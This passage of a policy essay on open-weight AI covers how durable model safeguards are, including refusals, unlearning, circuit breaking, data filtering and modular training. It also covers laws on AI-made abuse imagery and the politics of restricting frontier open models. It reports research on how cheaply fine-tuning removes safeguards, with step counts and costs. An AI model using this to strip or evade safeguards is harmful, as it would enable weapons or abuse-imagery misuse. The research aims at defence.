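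To measure how much harm openness adds in cyber attacks, investigators would have to record which model an attacker used, when they can tell, and whether a closed service would have refused to help. Tests could provide part of the answer if they compared an open model with the best closed model as ordinary customers get it, with its safeguards on. AISI and CAISI switched those safeguards off for their tests of Kimi K3.

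Even one engineered pandemic would be too many, so the best available substitute for counting incidents is a trial in which novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks that require the same skills. One group would use a search engine, another a closed model with its normal safeguards, and a third an open model with its safeguards removed. The difference between the last two groups' results would measure what openness adds to a novice's ability. To calculate expected harm, researchers would still have to estimate how many people want to start a pandemic, which no laboratory trial can measure.

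## Whether safeguards can survive release

The last group in that trial would have no safeguards because anyone who holds a model's weights can currently remove them. If developers could build safeguards that lasted, much of the dispute over open weights would end. Auditors could examine a model freely, and neither a classmate nor a terrorist would gain much by downloading it. Researchers have learned to make safeguards harder to undo, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* warns that enough fine-tuning on enough data can defeat any of them. The practical aim is to make defeating them as laborious as possible.

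### Refusals, filters and unlearning

Filters are separate programs that check users' requests and the model's answers. Whoever runs a downloaded copy of the model can turn them off, as anyone could with Stable Diffusion 1.

Refusals are only slightly more durable, because they are part of the weights, which further training can change. Developers normally add refusals near the end of training, after the model has learned biology and chemistry from an enormous amount of text, and the refusal training leaves most of that knowledge in place.

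Some researchers try to delete dangerous knowledge from a finished model, a process called unlearning. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites studies that reversed unlearning by fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples. Other researchers train the model to resist later modification. In one method, the developer disturbs the model's activations roughly as an attacker might, and adjusts the weights until the model still withholds the dangerous answer. In another, called circuit breaking, the developer trains the model so that dangerous subjects scramble its activations.

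Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, said progress on methods for resisting hostile fine-tuning had been very limited. The best ones could withstand a few dozen steps, or perhaps a couple of hundred. A step is one adjustment of the model's weights, based on a small batch of examples. Such methods may work better on image generators. Kamachee and colleagues cite a 2025 method that resisted up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on sexual content and still let the model learn from harmless pictures.

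### Keeping the knowledge out

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford tried keeping dangerous material out of the training data. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. One learned from an unfiltered collection of 550 billion tokens, and for the others they removed biology documents that might be relevant to weapons.

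The researchers had a language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, and a simple program searched the training data for those terms. More than 90% of the training documents contained fewer than two of the terms and were kept. The stricter version of the filter removed the rest. The milder version passed them to a small classifier in the last phase of training and restored those classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

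The researchers tested the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions on subjects such as virology, a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. The answers were easy to guess, since always picking the longest of the four got 46% right. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could guess from the answers alone. In a second test, the team scored each answer separately so that a model couldn't compare them.

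The filtered models did no better than chance on the second test, and about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. The researchers then simulated an attack by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens about the forbidden subjects. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with earlier safeguards. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it didn't restore the forbidden knowledge in the filtered models.

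This was a large improvement on a very low starting point. The attack used about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such run would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable text.

O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run 100 training steps can probably run thousands. They hope that getting the training text will be a bigger obstacle. Creating the harmless dataset and its test questions cost more than $200,000, and an attacker would need dangerous material, which takes rarer expertise to write. That hope is reasonable for unpublished laboratory know-how but weak for anything in a scientific journal.

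Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using what it reads later. When the researchers put the summary of a relevant paper into the prompt, the filtered models could answer questions about it. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the paper. (Someone who can find the right paper may also need the model less.)

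The models were small, weaker than others of their size, and not trained to hold a conversation. Filtering also probably works better for some harms than for others. When other teams filtered out toxic text, their models were sometimes easier to prompt into producing it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in few documents, such as how to modify a particular virus, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness.

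### What later experiments found

Filtering has since had mixed results. *Open Technical Problems* reports that it was ineffective in OpenAI's gpt-oss, but developers publish too little about what they remove for anyone to say why.

Maiwald and colleagues, several of them from the UK AI Security Institute, tested filtering on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion weights without any viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but left them about as good at predicting other proteins, and the effect grew with the model's size. But most of the decline in the largest model came from a single viral family, the retroviruses.

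Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost ability. The cost rose with model size, but even the largest model needed only $47 to $79 of computing time. Most of the relevant sequences are public, so the obstacle O'Brien and colleagues rely on is absent here. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering isn't a robust safeguard by itself and that governments or developers may have to control access to the models or the data.

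*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the *Deep Ignorance* models and argues that their advantage may not come from missing knowledge. Its fine-tuning runs were far shorter than those in the original study, so the dispute is still open.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with training against the unwanted knowledge. They used medicine as a stand-in for that knowledge and removed the most medical fifth of their training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting medical text. They then measured how many tokens of medical papers each model had to train on before it could predict such papers as well as a model trained on the unfiltered text.

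| Method | Tokens needed, 113 million weights | Tokens needed, 1.03 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.13 million | 0.10 million |
| Filtering individual medical words | 0.16 million | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 0.17 million | 0.15 million |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 0.39 million | 2.09 million |

In the larger model, suppression made the attacker's job 20 times longer than filtering alone, compared with three times in the smaller one. This trend would matter a great deal if it continued in models with hundreds of billions of weights, but nobody has tested that. Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the larger model's training data. On medical exam questions, the advantage over filtering individual words had also disappeared by the end of the attack. The figures can't be compared directly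 with those in *Deep Ignorance*, which used exam questions to decide when an attack had succeeded.

Together, these experiments suggest that safeguards work better when developers build them in during the main training than when they add them afterwards. If Moonshot reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability only after the main training, users could probably restore much of it cheaply.

### Modular training

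Vaccine researchers want a model that knows virology, so a developer that wants to sell them one and also publish a safer, filtered version has to train two models. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) propose a way to get both from one training run. They are mainly from AE Studio and Anthropic, and Amodei mentions their work in his July 2026 statement as a promising way to make open models safer.

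In one method, researchers add small modules to each layer of the model, one for each sensitive subject. When the training text is about virology, the training program switches on the virology module and always adjusts it, but adjusts the shared part of the model only some of the time. Knowledge of virology therefore builds up mostly in that module. The developer can later delete the module and publish the rest, while keeping the complete model on its own servers for vetted customers.

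The main experiment used a model with 800 million weights and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. With a module removed, the model did about as badly on that module's subject as one trained on filtered data, and it kept its other abilities. Producing five versions this way took a fifth of the computation needed to train five separate models. Models with up to 5 billion weights showed similar results.

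Modules also work better than filtering when some sensitive text goes undetected, as happens with any filter. In one test, the researchers labelled only half the training text by subject. An ordinary filter missed a lot of sensitive material, and models trained on the filtered text knew about as much of the forbidden subjects as a normal model does after 85% of its training. With modules, the figure was 60%. This is probably because a module that has begun to specialise in virology also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology text.

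Roland and colleagues tested resistance to fine-tuning with only about half a million tokens, and they expect an attacker with much more data to recover part of what they removed. They haven't tried the method on a frontier model or checked whether the separation survives the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. Some abilities may also be impossible to separate. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill whether the aim is to repair or exploit it, and a coding model without that skill would be hard to sell. Modular training therefore looks more promising for biology than for cyber attacks.

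### Filtering images

Image generators provide evidence from real use. Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion 1 on lightly filtered web images, removed sexual material from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2, and seems to have let it back in for Stable Diffusion XL after users complained. Kamachee and colleagues counted the modified versions of each model on Civitai.

| Base model | Versions tagged as sexual | Sexual versions per 100 others |
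|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | 37,075 | 49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 186 | 20 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 19,015 | 69 |

The drop from 37,075 sexual versions to 186 exaggerates the effect of filtering, because hardly anyone was adapting Stable Diffusion 2 for any purpose. The ratios imply that other versions also fell by about 99%, from roughly 76,000 to 930. The sexual share of all versions fell by about half, from 33% to 17%, which better measures how filtering affected the people who still adapted the model.

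The two effects are hard to separate, because some users left because the model couldn't make sexual pictures, while others complained that it was poor at depicting celebrities and imitating artists. Stability AI's filtering led its most active users to abandon the new model at a time when they could easily go back to the old one. A developer that filters voluntarily risks losing users to one that doesn't, and this risk is an argument for a legal duty that covers both.

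Filtering can also be too weak to help. One video model family dominated sexual content in Kamachee and colleagues' counts. Its developer had said in one sentence of its technical report that it filtered its training data, but didn't explain how.

Removing all child abuse material from the training data isn't enough to prevent a model from generating it, because a model can combine things it has only seen separately. Kale and colleagues showed this with a harmless substitute. They trained a model on pictures of blond people and pictures of people in glasses, with no picture of a blond person in glasses, and it could still produce one. A model that has learned what children look like and what naked adults look like may be able to combine those too.

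The developer could therefore remove either all sexual content or all pictures of children from the training data. Removing pictures of children works badly. Kale and colleagues cite an experiment in which Cretu and colleagues used glasses as a stand-in for nudity and removed 94% of the pictures of children. The model could still generate children wearing glasses. Even if a stricter filter succeeded, the model would be useless for illustrating a school textbook or a children's story. Removing sexual content restricts legitimate users less, though it rules out consensual adult material and can affect medical pictures.

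The law bans generating child abuse material for tests, which makes it hard to check whether these safeguards work. Many methods for making a model resist fine-tuning also require training on such material, which is mostly illegal. Biology researchers can use a harmless dataset that closely resembles the dangerous one, but researchers studying safeguards against child abuse material have had to make do with glasses as a stand-in.

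### What friction can achieve

Even a safeguard that experts can defeat may prevent much harm. A little extra difficulty deters many teenagers, as Kamachee and colleagues point out, and having to retrain a model, or even find a retrained one, may be enough. The researchers add that safeguards prevent some accidental harm and keep abusive uses from becoming normal. A law can also more easily single out offenders who had to defeat a safeguard on purpose.

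This works less well against a determined attacker. Suppose 1,000 people want to make a sexual picture of someone they know, and a safeguard makes 900 of them give up, preventing roughly 90% of the harm. Now suppose 1,000 people want to start a pandemic, each with a 1% chance of success, and the safeguard again stops 900. The chance that at least one succeeds falls only from almost 100% to 63%. In practice the reduction would probably be smaller, because the 100 who persist are likely to be the most capable.

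If would-be attackers are rare, a safeguard can be useful even if it only makes the model harder to retrain. If ten attackers each had a 1% chance of causing a pandemic, stopping nine would cut the overall chance from 9.6% to 1%. But a $100 bill for fine-tuning would hardly deter a group with the skills and equipment to grow a virus, so the safeguard would have to work mainly by making the right data hard to find. It would be most effective against a lone novice, who needs the model's help more and is less able to retrain it.

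Safeguards also slow people down only until someone shares a way around them. One skilled person can teach a filtered image generator to produce sexual content and upload the adapter, and others can then use it without that skill. For abuse imagery, then, safeguards in the model depend heavily on hosting platforms removing such versions. Platforms can remove files that thousands of people openly search for, but they can do much less about a retrained biology model that a few people share privately.

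### Who works on this, and what they haven't solved

The researchers who build these safeguards don't divide neatly into an ethics camp and a safety camp. Stephen Casper was joint first author of both *Deep Ignorance* and the study of video deepfakes, and Stella Biderman contributed to both. In his 2025 talk addressed to the AI safety community, Casper described sexual deepfakes, including those of children, as one of the first areas where AI is doing widespread and devastating harm. Kale and colleagues want AI safety researchers to treat preventing child abuse material as a central problem.

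*Open Technical Problems*, which Casper led, names 16 unsolved problems in five areas:

- **Training data.** Researchers don't know which harms filtering can prevent, how to filter accurately across many languages and kinds of media, or when a model can work out dangerous things from harmless material.
- **Training methods.** Safeguards added after the main training still give way too quickly.
- **Testing.** Developers need to test what a model can do after someone has tampered with it, and there is no agreement on how best to do so.
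- **Staged release.** A developer could publish most of a model and keep some layers on its own servers, but nobody has made this secure and efficient enough to compete with a full release.
- **Tracing.** Investigators who find a harmful model need ways to tell which model it came from and who changed it.

Progress on all five would be easier to judge if developers described the safeguards they already use. Casper and his co-authors looked at what the makers of popular open models had published about their safeguards and found little consistent or detailed information. Researchers therefore often can't tell whether a misused model had a safeguard that failed or never had one.

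## Laws against AI-made sexual abuse imagery and who supports them

Developers can't reliably stop people from retraining a published model to make abuse imagery, so some legislators have targeted the people who retrain it. In the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the British Parliament created one offence for tools that make child abuse images and another for tools that make fake intimate images of adults. Both offences depend on the tool's purpose, though they test it differently, and both apply whether or not a model's weights are open.

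### Britain's offence for child abuse generators

AI-made child abuse images were already illegal in Britain, but models fine-tuned to produce them were not, as the Home Office minister Lord Hanson explained in Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). The new offence applies to anyone who makes or adapts a "thing" for use in creating such images, or who possesses, supplies or offers to supply one. The thing can be a program, a file or an online service, and the maximum sentence is five years. The offence also covers things that only "facilitate" the creation of images, which matters for adapters because they can't produce anything without a base model.

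Parliament also extended the existing offence of possessing a "paedophile manual" to cover instructions for making abuse images with AI. A further offence, with a maximum sentence of ten years in prison, applies to people who run or moderate an internet service intending to facilitate child sexual abuse. Together, these laws would cover most of the activity that the Internet Watch Foundation's analysts saw on dark web forums, from training adapters to writing guides. But on 25 August 2026, the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still listed all three provisions as not in force.

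### Does it catch a general-purpose model?

The offence covers only tools made or adapted "for use for" creating child abuse images, which clearly includes an adapter trained on pictures of Olivia's abuse. The base model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, is almost certainly outside the offence because its developers made it to produce pictures of all kinds, even though it can produce abuse images.

An adapter's purpose is harder to prove when it also has innocent uses. Someone might train one on ordinary photographs of a child actor and upload it with an innocent description. A fan could use it to make a birthday card, but an offender could combine it with a second adapter trained on adult pornography. Because the file is the same either way, prosecutors would need other evidence of its purpose, such as where the maker advertised it or what they wrote to other users. Such evidence should be easy to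 find on a forum devoted to abuse, but much harder to find on a mainstream hosting platform.

Baroness Kidron, an independent member of the House of Lords, had proposed a broader offence. In March 2026 she complained that the government's version covered only files "deliberately and exclusively created" for child abuse (Hansard, 2026). The Act is slightly broader, since its offence omits the word "exclusively". Someone who adapted a model for both adult pornography and child abuse could presumably be convicted. But Kidron is right about the larger gap, because a company doesn't commit this offence merely by publishing a general image model without precautions.

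People who possess a generator have a defence if they can prove that they didn't know what it was and had no reason to suspect. Other defences cover preventing or investigating crime, and the work of the intelligence agencies and the regulator Ofcom, but none is specifically for academic research. A researcher who downloaded a suspicious adapter to find out whether it was made to generate abuse imagery could probably argue that they were investigating a crime. Someone who downloaded it to study how adapters work would have a weaker argument.

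### The offence for nudification tools

Since 29 June 2026, it has been an offence to make, adapt or supply tools that create fake intimate images, though not merely to possess them. The maximum sentence is three years. The new offence supplements one that took effect in February, which covers creating such an image of an adult without consent or asking someone else to, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Content moderation regulation in Data Use and Access Bill*. *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) describes the new offence as covering every intimate image generator, including AI models, even if people use it with consent.

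The test under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think that the defendant made or supplied the tool for this use. Calling an undressing app an art program therefore doesn't protect its seller. The test could also cover some models that have other uses. For example, the European start-up with the 8-billion-weight video model might supply it in England. If the company had trained it on ordinary films and advertised it to film-makers, a reasonable person would probably see it as a video tool. The answer might be different if the company had added a large collection of pornography to the training data and promoted the model with "uncensored" clips of celebrities.

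Defendants can still avoid conviction by proving that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent nonconsensual use. The owner of a closed service can show that it blocked requests and suspended users. The publisher of an open model must take nearly all its steps before release, such as filtering the training data and testing what happens when someone fine-tunes the model. A prosecutor might argue that keeping the weights private was another reasonable step, because the other safeguards would then have stayed in place. If a court agreed, this offence could prevent the open release of some image models, though only those that a reasonable person would regard as nudification tools.

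The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), published in October, provides guidance for the police on the offence. The guidance is non-statutory, so the courts decide what counts as a reasonable step.

### American law

The main federal law is the Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025. It bans publishing non-consensual intimate images (NCII), including AI-made ones, and since May 2026 it has required platforms to remove reported images within 48 hours. Ding and colleagues reviewed American legislation in May 2026 and found no other federal law aimed at AI-made NCII. The act covers the distribution of images and doesn't restrict the models that make them.

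Most state laws have the same limit. Ding and colleagues read 63 laws from 44 states and found that only five explicitly dealt with technology companies or tools. Those in California and New York concern removing images from websites, while the other three concern creating them. Tennessee made it an offence to possess, distribute or produce tools designed to make the prohibited material. Arkansas lets its attorney general sue a developer without reasonable safeguards if someone has used its tool to make a deepfake. Texas punishes individuals who create the images and exempts some developers of public AI tools. Minnesota passed a sixth law in May 2026, which forbids anyone who owns or controls a website, app or program from letting users nudify pictures with it.

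These laws would treat an ordinary open image model quite differently.

| Law | Required connection between tool and abuse | Ordinary open image model |
|---|---|---|
| British offence for child abuse generators | Someone made or adapted it for that use | Not caught |
| British offence for nudification tools | A reasonable person would think someone made or supplied it for that use | Caught only if the circumstances suggest this |
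| Tennessee | Someone designed it for that purpose | Not caught |
| Arkansas | Someone used it to make a deepfake, and it lacked reasonable safeguards | Could be caught |
| Minnesota | Its owner lets users nudify pictures with it | Probably not caught |

The Minnesota entry follows Ding and colleagues, who think the law covers apps but not models. That isn't certain, because the law also mentions downloading software, and a court might count a model as software. Arkansas's rule is the most demanding for developers of open models, since one user's misuse can expose a developer to liability even if the developer never intended it. But a developer who took sensible precautions could cite them in its defense.

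The US Constitution may limit Congress's power to ban AI-made sexual abuse imagery. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge of possessing obscene AI-made images of children against Steven Anderegg, whom prosecutors accused of making them with Stable Diffusion. The judge relied on a 1969 Supreme Court decision that people may possess obscene material in their own homes. He let the charges of producing and distributing the images proceed, and prosecutors appealed the dismissal.

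If higher courts accept this reasoning, a federal law copying Britain's possession offence would probably be hard to defend if applied to someone who kept a generator at home and made only images of fictional children. The ruling wouldn't protect people who use pictures of real children, so a law against adapters like those trained on images of Olivia's abuse would be easier to defend.

### European Union

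EU law on child abuse material is still based largely on a 2011 directive, written long before current image generators existed. The European Commission proposed a replacement in 2024. The European Parliament's negotiating position of June 2025 would criminalise AI systems designed or adapted primarily for child sexual abuse. This test again depends on a system's purpose, so it would not cover most base models.

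After the Grok scandal, the Parliament also voted in March 2026 to add nudification systems to the practices banned by the AI Act, exempting systems whose safety measures effectively prevent such use. In May, negotiators for the Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement on a ban. Like the British defence of reasonable steps, the Parliament's exemption raises the question of which safety measures count as effective when anyone with the weights can retrain the model.

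### Authorised testing

Hanson told the Lords that developers and safety organisations faced "significant legal jeopardy" because generating child abuse material is a crime even in a test. The government's solution is a new defence for people whom ministers authorise to test AI models. It covers child abuse material, NCII and extreme pornography. Ministers have to set the conditions in regulations approved by Parliament, and can make it a crime to break them. MLex's *AI developers to face new UK testing rules* (2025) names the Internet Watch Foundation as a possible tester.

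The defence itself permits testing but doesn't require it, although MLex describes the change as imposing new obligations on developers. Before release, an outside tester needs the developer's cooperation. Once the weights are public, an authorised tester can download and test the model without asking the developer, but the developer can no longer withdraw it. The defence could therefore produce much better evidence about open models without preventing any bad releases. BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reports that some campaigners wanted the government to do more.

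The United States has no equivalent. Kale and colleagues explain that American hotlines are allowed to hold abuse material but not to test whether a model can generate it. The police are allowed to run such tests but sometimes lack the money or expertise. Developers either test harmless substitutes or avoid the subject.

### When a researcher could be prosecuted

Germany's general rules on helping someone commit a crime could apply to a person who publishes an ordinary image model. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026) examines when that might happen. Two computer scientists wrote a scenario in which a user downloads a general-purpose model and makes realistic child abuse images with it, then varied details such as the model's safeguards and terms of use. Two prosecutors and two legal scholars analysed the cases separately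 before settling their differences.

They concluded that the user is the main offender but that the publisher may be guilty of aiding and abetting. To be convicted, the publisher must have intended to help, or at least have recognised that the abuse might happen and accepted it. Carelessness isn't enough. German criminal law applies only to individuals, so the accused would be a researcher, an independent developer or a company's legal representative.

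Several facts could help a prosecutor prove intent:

- The publisher advertised the model for making nude images.
- It had no safeguards, or they were clearly worse than the best available.
- The publisher's technical expertise makes it hard to believe that they didn't foresee the misuse.

Terms of use that forbid child abuse material don't protect a model's publisher, and can even be evidence that the publisher foresaw the danger. Hosting the model outside Germany doesn't guarantee protection either, because German prosecutors can pursue these crimes even when they happen abroad and involve no Germans.

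If someone else has modified the model, responsibility shifts mainly to the last person to do so. That should reassure developers who worry that someone will retrain their filtered models on pornography. The original developer could still be liable, but intent would be harder to prove.

The timing rule is more worrying for researchers because, on this analysis, safeguards have to be up to date when a user downloads a model, not when the developer publishes it. Suppose a university group publishes a photorealistic image model in 2026 with the best safeguards then available, and puts a copy in a permanent archive so others can check its results. Someone who downloads it in 2029 gets three-year-old safeguards, and the group may have no way to update or delete the archived copy. Archiving the model is good scientific practice, but it would add to the group's legal risk.

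Mojica-Hanke and colleagues recommend hosted models over downloadable ones, since a host can keep improving the safeguards. They suggest that researchers who do publish weights use cleaner training data, staged release and archives that allow removal. But they accept that current law might unintentionally criminalise sharing open-weight models and that legislators may want to clarify it.

They knew of no criminal case against a provider of generative AI, and other German lawyers might disagree with their reading. But in 1998 a Munich court gave the head of the internet provider CompuServe's German subsidiary a two-year suspended sentence because customers had reached child abuse material through the service. A higher court overturned the conviction the following year. A careful researcher would probably escape conviction too, but the possibility of prosecution may deter a university from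 publishing a model.

### Hosting platforms and the companies behind them

Both British offences exempt online services that store other people's files, provided the service didn't know that an upload was an illegal generator and removed it promptly once it found out. The exemption is broad enough to cover Hugging Face and Civitai. It gives them good reason to act on complaints, but little reason to search for illegal models themselves.

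Kidron tried to change this with an amendment that would have made online services assess and address the risk of people using them to create or share child abuse material. The Conservative spokesman, Lord Davies, supported the aim but asked who would judge whether a company's assessment was good enough. Hanson said the duty would overlap with the Online Safety Act and create legal uncertainty, and he offered a separate amendment on chatbots. Kidron replied that officials had been unable to tell her that Hanson's amendment would cover other generative models. The Lords rejected her amendment by 145 votes to 121.

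So far, platforms' own rules have mattered at least as much as the law. Hugging Face generally prohibits models that can generate child abuse material, though Kale and colleagues say platforms differ in how well they enforce such rules. Civitai said it banned models of real people because of demands from payment companies as well as new laws. In 2025, 47 state attorneys general asked Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and other payment companies to cut off sellers of NCII and of the tools that make it.

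Pressure on suppliers can work quickly. Mr. Deepfakes, a site with more than 650,000 users, shut down permanently in May 2025 after a company it relied on withdrew its service. Many nudification sites also depend on large companies. An audit of 85 such sites, cited by Ding and colleagues, found that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 and that Google's sign-in service worked on 53. Apple and Google removed dozens of nudification apps from their stores after press coverage.

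Bans don't stop people from uploading their copies elsewhere. The number of banned Civitai models that reappeared on Hugging Face was about a seventh of the number of celebrity models Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai, though copies may also have gone to other sites. A popular model that reappears can still do a lot of damage, so counting models doesn't show how much abuse the ban prevented. Researchers would need to compare downloads before and after the models moved.

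Researchers also know little about which models nudification apps use. Ding and colleagues found no study that connected the apps to particular models, and the apps' developers don't disclose this. If most of the apps run on a few open models, better safeguards in those models might prevent a lot of abuse. If they mostly use closed models through an API, the companies that own those models could cut off the apps' access.

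### Who supports these laws

Groups that disagree about open weights support punishing people who build tools for sexual abuse. The Internet Watch Foundation and Kale and colleagues want building such tools to be a crime, and Kapoor and colleagues supported a crackdown on models tailored to non-consensual intimate imagery despite their general optimism about open models. Kidron welcomed the British offence covering generators of child abuse imagery, though she thought it too narrow.

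The House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act by 409 votes to 2, and disagreement over it was mostly about how to remove images. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, opposed it, warning that the 48-hour removal deadline would lead platforms to remove lawful material and that people could misuse the complaints system. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns for victims of image-based abuse, welcomed the criminal ban but also feared that the removal rules could be misused. The law doesn't restrict AI models, so these objections had little to do with openness.

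Narrow offences seem to win support from people who disagree about broader restrictions, partly because they place few demands on most developers. An auditor can keep using Stable Diffusion, and research into how language models work is unaffected when the police seize an adapter made to generate child abuse imagery. Supporters also don't have to agree about pandemics or the power of large companies.

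This agreement is likely to weaken as the laws move from abusive adapters towards the base model. Kale and colleagues want regulators to examine fine-tuning software, including programs that hobbyists also use to make harmless pictures. Regulating that software would affect far more people than criminalising abusive adapters. Many child-protection advocates and some safety researchers would probably support a duty to filter training data, but small developers could object to the cost and artists to the loss of nude images. The vote on Kidron's amendment was an early sign of such a split, although members had party instructions, so their votes are a poor measure of what they believed.

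## Proposals to restrict the most capable open models and who has sided with whom

Advocates who agree about abusive adapters have disagreed about the most capable language models. They have had to take sides on those models four times since 2023: before an international summit, during a federal inquiry, over a Californian bill, and after the release of a Chinese model in July 2026. If the prediction that Farahany relays were right, people who worry about bias would have favoured openness each time, and people who worry about catastrophe would have favoured closure.

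### Mozilla's joint statement, October 2023

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to a US Senate committee that a government agency should license the most capable AI models. Some catastrophic-risk researchers and campaigners then focused on open releases. In September, as Britain prepared to host the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued that some future models might be too dangerous to open-source. The same month, Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, led a protest outside Meta's San Francisco office because the company had published Llama's weights.

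Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, published a joint statement on 31 October, the day before the summit. The signatories accepted that people could misuse open models, but said this was also true of closed ones and that public scrutiny tends to make technology safer. They called it naive to believe that only tight private control could protect society, and asked governments to support a range of approaches.

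The statement's signatories included Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who thinks fears of an AI takeover are misplaced, and Deborah Raji, who is known for auditing AI systems for bias. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI also signed. Her organisation had argued for open models partly because it took such dangers seriously. The statement therefore had support from both ethics and safety advocates, while the calls for restriction came mainly from safety advocates.

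At the summit, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to cooperate on the risks of advanced AI, but they set no limits on open weights. Mozilla's statement probably had little to do with this, because a two-day meeting that included both the United States and China was unlikely to produce any binding rules.

### The NTIA inquiry, 2024

In February 2024, soon after President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to study open-weight models, the department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, asked for public comments. Mozilla and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties group, led a letter urging the government to protect openness. Researchers at Stanford and Princeton, including Bommasani and Kapoor, asked NTIA to judge open models by their marginal risk.

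Free-market groups reached a similar conclusion for different reasons. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argues that open models increase competition, help non-profits like the institute, and may have constitutional protection. It also calls the distinction between open and closed models somewhat arbitrary.

OpenAI wanted developers to assess severe risks before publishing weights. The Center for AI Policy, a lobbying group concerned with catastrophic risk, went further and proposed requiring a permit for the most advanced systems, whether open or closed. The group published its proposal as model legislation in April, while NTIA was still working on its report.

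NTIA's report, published in July 2024, recommended no immediate restrictions. The agency found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, so it recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act. This was a provisional win for supporters of openness. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his AI Action Plan that July directed federal agencies to encourage open models.

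### California's SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have had to assess such a model, take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and hire outside auditors. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

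The bill didn't ban open weights, but early versions included two duties that the publisher of an open model could hardly fulfil. The developer had to be able to shut the model down, and remained responsible for versions that other people had modified. Wiener limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control, and shifted responsibility for a modified model to anyone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning it.

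The bill would still have held the original developer answerable for its precautions if an attacker spent $100 fine-tuning its model. Since no known safeguard reliably survives fine-tuning, a developer might have concluded that reasonable care meant keeping a dangerous model closed. That gave people worried about engineered pandemics a good reason to support the bill and people who needed the weights a good reason to oppose it.

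The bill's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth group Encode Justice (now Encode) and Economic Security Project Action, which campaigns against concentrated economic power. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known researchers who warn of catastrophic risk, supported it. So did the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women, which usually campaign on more immediate harms. After amendments, Anthropic concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

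OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. Fei-Fei Li, who co-founded Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, warned that it would harm academic research and open-source development. Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI jointly sent their concerns to the legislature. This put Mozilla on the opposite side from the National Organization for Women, which also campaigns on present harms, and EleutherAI on the opposite side from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which also takes catastrophic risk seriously.

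The legislature passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. On the same day he signed two laws against AI-made child abuse material, which apply regardless of the model's size.

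### Kimi K3 and the letter of 24 July 2026

Kimi K3's launch on 16 July 2026 revived the argument at the federal level, this time about foreign models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that the Trump administration considered acting against open models, including by sanctioning Chinese companies accused of distilling American models. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, thought the administration was certain to add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List, which limits what American firms can supply to them. Masnick expected an attempt to ban the use of Chinese models in the United States, much as Congress had tried to force the sale or closure of TikTok.

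These measures would have had quite different effects, and the administration hadn't settled on any of them. According to Tech Policy Press, the industry campaigned because some officials had suggested that export controls and other restrictions were imminent.

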